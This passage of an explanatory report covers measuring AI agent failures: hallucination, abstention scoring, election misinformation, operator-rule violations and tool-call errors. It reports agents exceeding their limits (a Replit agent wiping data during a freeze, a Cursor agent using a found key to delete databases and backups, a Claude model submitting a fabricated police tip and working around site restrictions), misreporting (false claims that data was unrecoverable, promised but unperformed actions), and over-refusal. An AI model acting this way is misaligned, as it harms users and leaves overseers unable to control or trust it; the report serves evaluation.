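Training could teach a model these distinctions, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest penalizing leaks during training. But training can also make leaks more likely. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned only to be more helpful can start adding private memories where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An operator who fine-tunes an agent therefore has to repeat its privacy tests, even if the new training data contain nothing private.

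## False statements and policy violations in conversation

A conversational agent can do harm without disclosing secrets, by stating something false or by promising a customer something the operator's rules forbid. Such a reply usually reads as smoothly as a correct one, so the customer cannot easily notice the problem.

### Why models state falsehoods

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

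Their explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The model learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only know the ones it has seen. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday is not in the text. A model that imitates the text will give dates for these people too, and a guessed date is wrong 364 times out of 365. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contained no errors.

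For arbitrary facts of this kind, the exact bound is

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \kappa,$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). With 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract only about 2 percentage points. With one million they subtract more than 12.

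The last term, κ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. Pretraining tends to make κ small, because a model that systematically gave such statements too much or too little probability could improve its training score by rescaling those probabilities.

The bound is a special case of a result that generating valid statements is, in a specific sense, at least as hard as recognizing them. Suppose someone uses the model to classify statements from a mixture, half valid and half random errors, and counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate when generating statements is then at least about twice its error rate when classifying them, again minus small corrections.

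The result does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would have a large κ, so the bound would not apply. The same is true of a model that has learned to admit ignorance in later training.

### Guessing and abstaining

Later training reduces hallucinations, but developers judge the results largely by benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is always at least as good. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

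A penalty of L points for each wrong answer changes this. The expected score for guessing becomes

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess at 30% confidence | Guess at 60% | Guess at 90% | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 | 90% |

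*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. The paper proposes stating the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. It recommends adding this to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence compared with the scores that developers advertise.

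The first half of the argument doesn't fully account for whether statements are true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a fact as anything the source of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it made a true statement that was absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper mostly avoids this problem by dividing statements directly into valid ones and errors. It still assumes that the training text is error-free, but real text contains errors, which should only lead to more errors from the model.

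The second half shows that current scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the problem this causes. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six older open models about concepts that do not exist. The models invented a meaning 33.4% of the time, but when asked directly whether the concept existed, they were wrong only 16.2% of the time. So models often answer when they could have recognized that the concept was invented, as the guessing theory predicts. But the models that declined more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. A change in scoring might therefore make models decline more often without making them much better at distinguishing real concepts from invented ones.

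Telling a model the penalty is not enough either. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models from late 2025 on the SimpleQA questions with the penalty stated. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Years of training under the old scoring may have caused this overconfidence, in which case the result supports the theory. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical difficulty, since real users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be.

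### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

The three birthdays DeepSeek gave contradicted each other, so anyone who asked twice would have noticed a problem. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls such errors confabulations, where the model lacks the knowledge and its answers are arbitrary or differ between samples. Other errors are the same every time, for example because a mistake is common in the training text.

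Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, detects confabulations. The software samples several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the probability in group c. Suppose a voter asks for a registration deadline, and ten samples give four different dates, in groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. H is then about 1.28, and the software can withhold the answer. If the model instead learned the deadline from the previous election and gives it in all ten samples, H is 0, the same as for a correct answer. No number of further samples would reveal the mistake.

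A simpler check now works on much stronger models. Kalai and colleagues had each of the four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the software kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
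|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. It removed only a third of Claude's, probably because Claude was already declining about a third of the questions, including many it would otherwise have guessed at. The remaining wrong answers were mostly ones the model gave twice. The check also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would not use it.

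To catch a repeated error, the operator needs information from outside the model, such as web search results or an official document. A second model may help, but not reliably, because different models can fail on the same question, as many did in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Conformal methods can remove unsupported claims from an answer with a statistical guarantee, but they depend on a score that separates true claims from false ones.

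### How often current models get facts wrong

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, distinguishes abstentions from wrong answers. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining does not lower the score. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13.

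The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so it measures how often a model guesses when it should abstain. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026), a blog post from June, lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for the open-weight GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy in April, 57%. Together, its two figures mean that it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined to answer only 6%.

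Version 1.1 of the benchmark, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, which suggests that few models have memorized the public ones. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that this Google model, then unreleased, had the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the 4.2% has the benchmark's usual meaning, the model answered at most 2.3% of all questions incorrectly. This is a large improvement on GPT-5.5, even allowing for the change of questions. But a model that gets half of the questions right at this rate has to decline nearly all of the others.

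Rates vary just as much on questions that have no answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, from July 2026, asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and allowed "NA" as a reply. The share of species for which a model made up an answer ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. The full-size GPT-5 made up answers for 2.5%, so the smallest model in that family had the lowest rate. A general error rate for language models is therefore a poor predictor of any particular model's rate.

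### Voting questions in the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) tested seven AI products on common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and published the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics, such as how and when to register, were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Both percentages are empirical risks, the first for any factual error and the second for errors that could keep someone from voting.

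Error rates varied more by product than by question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Assuming every product supplied the same number of answers, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features) averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

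McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface rather than its website. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions.

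Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. The two sets of results are compatible because this test recorded whether the models searched, not whether their answers were right, and a search can return an outdated page.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting during a sample week before mid-October. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a share of over 5% on Election Day. If the mix of election questions and the error rate stayed the same, wrong answers about voting contributed about ten times as much to Claude's overall generation risk that day as in the sample week, with no change in the model.

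### Two senses of policy violation

A policy violation can mean two different things. The company that provides the model forbids certain content to everyone, such as instructions for weapons or fake messages meant to keep people from voting. The operator, for instance a bank or an airline, adds rules of its own about what its agent may promise or advise. An offer of a refund is harmless in itself, so a filter for dangerous content would not stop an agent that offers one against the airline's policy. The operator needs a separate r, based on its own rules. (Rules about the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before paying a refund, matter mostly for agents with tools.)

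The best-known case of the second kind involved Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could fly first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The same reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused.

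*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the airline never explained how it worked and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, but the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on whether it was.

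In a larger case in May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful falsehoods in its AI Overviews because, as Voss reports, the text was Google's "own statement" rather than a search result. But professionals who pass on a model's output as their own work are themselves held responsible for it. By June 2026, a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court fined two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases.

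### Rules that give way during a conversation

An agent may follow a rule at first and break it a few messages later. NPR tested Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini by posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. Bot Mutiny reports that all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. The testers then said, for example, that they were "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative, though none gave one to the independent. Grok first said "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for", then gave a quick list.

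In 8 of the 15 combinations of chatbot and voter, the first refusal did not last. A test that scored only the first reply would have found no violations. The sample is tiny, though, and OpenAI objected that the test was designed to get a particular response and does not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. In Anthropic's data, about 0.01% of US conversations included a request to be told whom or what to vote for. The results are better evidence of how firm the refusals are than of how often voters receive such lists.

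Whether a response counts as a violation also depends on the rule. Anthropic said that Claude's two lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts, which is arguably different from an endorsement. A list of candidates who share a voter's stated views might score 0 under a rule that forbids only endorsements, but it scores 1 under a rule that forbids naming anyone to vote for.

An agent has more chances to break a rule in a long conversation, and a user can rephrase a request until one version works. In *Loose Lips*, leaks between agents increased with the number of rounds. Training may add to the problem. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a 2026 guide for life scientists, warns that training models to be helpful also makes them tend to agree with users. An operator whose rules must hold for a whole conversation should therefore score whole conversations, including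 some in which the user persists.

### Refusing too much

An agent can also fail by refusing something it should do. Innovating for the Public Good reports that when the election researchers asked the same voting questions in Spanish and English, 32% of the Spanish answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% of the English ones. If r counted only false statements, these failures would have lowered the measured risk.

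Without measuring both hallucinations and refusals of answerable questions, it is hard to tell whether a model is better at judging when to abstain or just abstains more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave correct descriptions equally often (38.8%). Llama abstained more and hallucinated on 30.0% of questions, against 58.7% for Gemma, so it was more cautious without giving fewer correct answers. But GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which would make either a frustrating assistant. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated hallucinations by two older OpenAI models, but they then also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

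An agent that refuses everything never says anything false or forbidden, so r has to include a cost for refusals:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ is false or breaks a rule}\\ w & \text{if } y \text{ declines a permitted request}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose one agent answers every question and gets 14% wrong, while another declines half of the questions and gets 2% of the total wrong. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a declined question has a loss of w, the first agent's risk is 0.14 and the second's is 0.02 + 0.5w. The second agent is therefore better only if w is below 0.24.

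The value of w also determines how confident an agent should be before it answers. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected r of 1 − p, and declining has an r of w, so the agent should answer when p is greater than 1 − w. With w = 0.1, it should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, the same threshold as with a 9-point penalty in the scoring table. It should always guess when w = 1, as on an ordinary benchmark, and never answer when w = 0.

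Refusals should not all be given the same weight. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that cannot answer tell the user where to find reliable information. If a chatbot is unsure of Michigan's voter registration deadline, a link to the state's election office lets the voter look it up in a minute, whereas simply declining to answer may leave the voter unregistered.

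## Tool-using agents: wrong order, missed goals and unsafe calls

An agent with tools can pay a refund as well as promise one. It pays by making a tool call, which has a name, arguments and a result. To refund a broken kettle, the model might generate the name `pay_refund` with four arguments: order 1042, item "kettle", amount 38.00 and destination "original card". The software around the model runs the payment function with these values and adds the result, perhaps a receipt number or an error message, to the prompt. The model generates the name and arguments token by token, so they can differ from run to run like any other text it generates.

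The software can check the form of a call before running it, and reject a tool that doesn't exist or an amount that isn't a number. But this check would miss a misplaced decimal point, because 380.00 is as valid a number as 38.00.

### How a run goes wrong

*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, separates four measures of tool use: whether the agent picks a suitable tool, whether the arguments are correct, whether the call executes, and whether the agent still finishes the task after a tool fails. These measures help locate faults, but a run can also fail because the agent makes otherwise acceptable calls in the wrong order.

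| Failure | Example in a refund |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent cancels the whole order instead of refunding one item |
| Wrong argument | It refunds $380 instead of $38 |
| Missing precondition | It never checks whether the return period has ended |
| Wrong order | It pays, then asks the customer to prove their identity |
| Repeated action | The payment service responds slowly, so the agent calls it again and pays twice |
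| Early stop | It tells the customer the money is on its way but never calls the payment tool |
| Goal not met | It refunds the kettle but not the toaster the customer also returned |
| Unsafe external call | It sends the customer's address and card details to a courier's website to look up a parcel |

Most of these failures leave the shop's database in the wrong state, so a grader that compares the final database with the correct one will find them. The grader can miss three of them: a skipped check when the order happened to be eligible; data sent to a courier, which doesn't change the shop's own records; and steps taken in the wrong order that still produce the correct final database.

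### The refund rule as a state machine

Suppose a shop requires its agent to verify the customer's identity, check that the order is eligible, get confirmation of the exact amount and destination, and only then pay. A state machine expresses this rule as a set of states and a table of moves between them. In the table below, each row is a current state, each column is an event, and each cell gives the next state.

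| Current state | Identity verified | Order found eligible | Customer confirms | Agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Verified | Start | Start | Violation |
| Verified | Verified | Eligible | Verified | Violation |
| Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Confirmed | Violation |
| Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Paid |
| Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid | Violation |

A run that enters Violation stays there and has r = 1. A step taken too early has no effect, so the agent has to repeat it at the right time. The last row catches double payments. If the agent changes the amount after the customer has agreed, the software should move the run back from Confirmed to Eligible, because the customer agreed to a different amount.

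Now suppose Dana asks for a refund on the kettle, and the agent handles the request in two different ways on two runs.

| Step | Run A | State | Run B | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifies Dana's email address | Verified | Finds the order eligible | Start |
| 2 | Finds the order eligible | Eligible | Pays $38 to the original card | Violation |
| 3 | Gets Dana's yes to $38 on the original card | Confirmed | Verifies Dana's email address | Violation |
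| 4 | Pays $38 to the original card | Paid | Gets Dana's yes to the refund | Violation |

Both runs leave the same database, with one $38 refund on Dana's card. A grader that checks only the end state gives both runs r = 0. A grader that searches the log for the four required steps does the same, since Run B contains all four.

The order of the calls still matters, because the identity check in Run B came too late to stop the payment. Suppose the shop also pays refunds as gift cards, and 1% of requests come from impostors who ask for a gift card. An agent that always behaves as in Run B will pay every impostor whose purchase is eligible for a refund. If the test set contains only honest customers, the agent's end-state risk on that set is zero.

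This table is stricter than some shops would want. Looking up an order changes nothing, so an operator might let the agent check eligibility first, provided that it doesn't tell an unverified caller what it found. That would take an extra state. The table also covers only one half of the specification. An agent that never pays anybody never enters Violation, so the operator needs a separate r for eligible customers whose runs end in any state other than Paid. (Software can also use such a table to block a payment before it happens, which is a matter for the later section on checking each output.)

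### Compounding over steps

A refund takes four steps, but many tasks take dozens. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n steps contains no error with probability

$$p^n.$$

| Correct per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

The 60.5% figure, which people often cite as a reason why agents can't do long tasks, is calculated correctly but assumes that steps are independent. In a real run they are not, so the actual figure can be higher or lower.

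Agents recover from many errors. For example, when a call fails with the message "no such order", the model usually generates a corrected call. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and repairs 80% of those errors before they do harm. Then 0.2% of steps cause a lasting fault, and 90.5% of 50-step runs end without one.

Errors also cause further errors. An agent that opens the wrong order will read the wrong price from it and offer the customer the wrong amount, because the mistaken result stays in the prompt and the model uses it in every later step. Suppose a run succeeds if it contains at most one error. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, 91% of 50-step runs would succeed. If the first error raises the error rate of every later step to 20%, only 64% would succeed.

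How the 99% is measured also matters. In the last example, 1% was the error rate of an agent that had made no mistake so far. If 1% is instead the average over all steps of real runs, including steps after a mistake, then first errors must be rarer than 1%. If the error rate still jumps to 20% after the first mistake, about 92% of 50-step runs would contain no errors, and the rest would contain about six each. The same 99% per-step success rate can therefore mean very different results for whole runs, so it is safer to measure whole runs than to multiply per-step rates.

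### τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench and its successors are the most widely used tests of whole runs in customer service. The identity and confirmation rules above come from τ-bench, which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched in June 2024. It has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with it.

τ²-bench followed in 2025. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents with simulated users, describes its main addition, 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. The agent may need the customer to change a setting on a phone, for example, so it can now fail by giving good instructions at the wrong moment or by not checking whether the customer followed them.

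The current version, τ³-bench, dates from March 2026. It corrects some older tasks and adds two harder tests, one of speech and one of rules the agent has to look up.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) compares text agents with voice agents that listen and talk at the same time, as on a telephone. On its 278 tasks, GPT-5 completed 85% in text with reasoning on. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% with background noise and a range of accents. Ray and colleagues traced 79% to 90% of the failures to the agents' own behavior rather than the test setup.

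The other addition, described in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), tests agents on banking tasks whose rules are scattered through a large collection of documents. The agent has to find the right procedure in these documents and even learn from them which tools it has. In the refund example, the shop's rule would be on page 40 of a manual instead of in the prompt. Sierra put the remaining room for improvement in single-try success at about 63 percentage points, so the best agent completed about 37% of the tasks. Several stronger models have come out since that analysis, which dates from the time of Claude Opus 4.7, so the best score is probably higher now.

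For newer models too, completing a task every time is still much harder than completing it once. On the 507 business tasks described earlier, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in about two thirds of its runs, but it succeeded on all 20 tries for fewer than half of the tasks.

τ-bench scores need some caution even after the corrections. According to *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, the benchmark still contains tasks that nobody can solve and tasks with more than one right answer, and its method of combining scores overestimates some models. An earlier extension to five other languages relied mainly on machine translation, which made the conversations unnatural. An operator in Osaka or Madrid therefore can't assume that an English score carries over.

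### Scoring the steps as well as the result

Like the original, most benchmarks in this family score a run mainly by its outcome. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how much this misses. They ran three models from 2025 four times on each of the original shop and airline tasks, and had GPT-5 read the full record of each run.

Under the stricter score, a success counted only if the agent met six further conditions. Its actions had to follow the policy, and its statements about the policy had to be true. Its claims about what it had done had to match the log, and the prices, dates and other data it reported had to match what the tools had returned. It also had to respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions.

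| Model and task type | Success | Success with no violation | All four runs succeed | All four succeed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

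Depending on the model and task type, 27% to 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks when scored by end state alone, but fell well behind it on the stricter score, which also counted violations.

Most of GPT-5's violations appear to be random, since on most shop tasks it was able to follow the rules but sometimes didn't. It completed 87% of the tasks without a violation on at least one of four tries, but only 24% on all four.

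Many of the violations behind these figures were in what the agents said, so the figures are not the share of successes in which the agent did something forbidden. Of GPT-5's violations on the airline tasks, 35% were actions against the policy, 30% were false statements about the policy and 19% were mismatches between what the agent claimed and what it did. GPT-5 repeatedly got the customer's confirmation, promised to act and then never made the tool call. Mistral-Large-3 more often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds.

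GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which is not ideal. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes it had flagged and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the verdicts, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the flagged violations are real, but it does not show how many the judge missed. The stricter score also treats every violation as equally bad, which they list as a limitation.

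They also found faults in the test. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent had no chance to carry it out, and some runs scored as successes by accident.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found the same gap in τ²-bench using AgentPex, a tool that checks the record of a run against the rules in the agent's instructions. Among runs with a perfect τ² score, the most common violation (449 of 723 instances) was combining text for the customer and a tool call in one message, which the instructions forbid. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. One such reply correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

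Neither rule seems very important compared with an identity check, so a raw count of broken rules can exaggerate the danger as badly as an end-state score can hide it. Still, an agent that skips the calculator for easy sums may also skip it for hard ones. The count is more useful if an operator first marks which rules protect people.

A test can instead name the intermediate steps that matter. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares τ-bench with ToolSandbox, a 2025 benchmark of 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools. ToolSandbox scores intermediate milestones and forbidden events as well as the final result. For the refund agent, "identity verified" would be a milestone and "paid before confirmation" a forbidden event. Writing milestones for every scenario takes more work, which may be why end-state grading persists. *When Interfaces Speak* also introduces a benchmark of 1,000 tasks across ten domains,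 in which agents build a form for the user to fill in and then act on the answers. It requires only that the final database match exactly.

### Deleted databases

The most widely reported failures of tool-using agents are deletions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* on blogs.ua.es, he had worked with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts, then told it to freeze the code.

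Fortune (2025) reported that during the freeze, the agent ran unauthorized commands on the live system and wiped the data of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Lemkin's account in SFist (2025), it then fabricated reports and user data and claimed the lost data could not be recovered. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, and Replit did recover the data.

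A freeze is about the simplest possible ordering rule, with a single state in which every change is a violation. Evidently nothing outside the model enforced it. The false claim about recovery was a separate failure, and potentially a more harmful one, because a user who believed it might not have tried the rollback. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of what went wrong.

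In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Smith (2026) reports in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent was doing a routine task for the startup, PocketOS, when it found an access key in the code. It used the key to reach the production database, then deleted the database and afterwards the backups. PocketOS was one of the three companies mentioned earlier that recovered their data from a copy the agent could not reach.

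Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In the table of failures, this is a wrong argument, because the same command would have been harmless if it had named the test database.

Two reports from the fall of 2026 are less certain. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by the coding agent Claude Code. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season and months of work, so the show could not air.

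Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The cases show that such failures happen outside the laboratory, but they can't be used to calculate an empirical risk because nobody knows how many runs they came from.

### A false tip to the police

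An agent can also do harm by adding made-up information. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission, which said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

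The police told the Associated Press that they did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them in October (AP report in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They then found it in the website's records; it had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

No tool failed in this run. The page was real, the form worked, and the submission was a valid call with valid arguments. The model's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but they did not prohibit other form submissions. Like the user who never mentioned MD5, whoever wrote them presumably thought some things were too obvious to state, in this case that an agent should not invent evidence in a murder case. A list of forbidden actions is a poor specification for an agent that can reach the whole web, because its writer would have to anticipate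 every page.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved federal, state and local government websites. In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the last step, which is a clear ordering failure. Anthropic attributes most cases to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

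Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. That seems a fair description of the outcomes, though the outcome in the police case depended on a spam filter. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. It is also changing its training to make such behavior less likely.

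### When nobody can take it back

A bank can hold a chatbot's reply for review, but a tool call takes effect as soon as the software runs it, and the record that would reveal a mistake is complete only afterward. An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds finishes before a person can notice, let alone stop it. An operator who reads every trajectory the next morning can measure the empirical risk accurately but is too late to prevent any of the harm.

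Agents that take actions also can't rely on a defense that works for text, which is to sample ten replies to the same question, compare them and send only one. The unsent replies do no harm, whereas every refund an agent issues takes effect. The agent can sample ten proposals for its next call and run only one, but the later steps depend on that call's result, which isn't known until it runs. Sampling whole runs requires a copy of the environment, such as a test database, and no such copy exists for a police department or a customer's inbox.

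Backups can make a deletion reversible, as in the database experiment described earlier, but an email can't be unsent. Undoing many other actions creates new problems. Replit's rollback, for instance, discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. A company can sometimes reclaim a mistaken refund, but only by asking a customer to give money back.

An agent with tools can cause harm by stopping partway through a task, whereas a chatbot that is unsure can decline to answer and leave the customer no worse off. Suppose an agent is moving a passenger to a different flight. It cancels the old ticket, finds that the new flight has just sold out, and passes the case to a person. The passenger now has no ticket. Booking the new seat first would avoid this, but the passenger would briefly hold two tickets, which some airlines' rules may forbid. Where they do,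 the agent has to decide whether it is confident enough to complete the change before it cancels anything.

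## Bounding the failure rate from a sample of runs

Suppose a shop tests its refund agent on 200 requests, and in 3 of them the agent pays without checking the customer's identity. The empirical risk is 1.5%. If the true risk is also 1.5%, a second test on 200 fresh requests would produce one failure or none about a fifth of the time, and six or more about a twelfth of the time. The shop sees only one test and can't tell whether the result was lucky. An agent with a true risk of nearly 4% would produce three failures or fewer in 5% of such tests.

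To get a certificate, the operator adds a margin to the observed failure rate, large enough that the resulting limit falls below the true rate in at most a fraction δ of tests. The three standard ways to calculate the margin all assume that the runs are independent draws from the conditions of use and that the operator fixed the number of runs in advance. An operator who keeps adding runs until the limit looks good will get a limit that is too low in more than a fraction δ of tests.

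### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, works for any risk function with values between 0 and 1. It limits the probability that the sample mean falls at least t below the true risk. For any positive number λ,

$$\Pr(R-\hat R_n \ge t) \le e^{-\lambda n t}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda (R-r_i)}\right] \le e^{-\lambda n t + n\lambda^2/8},$$

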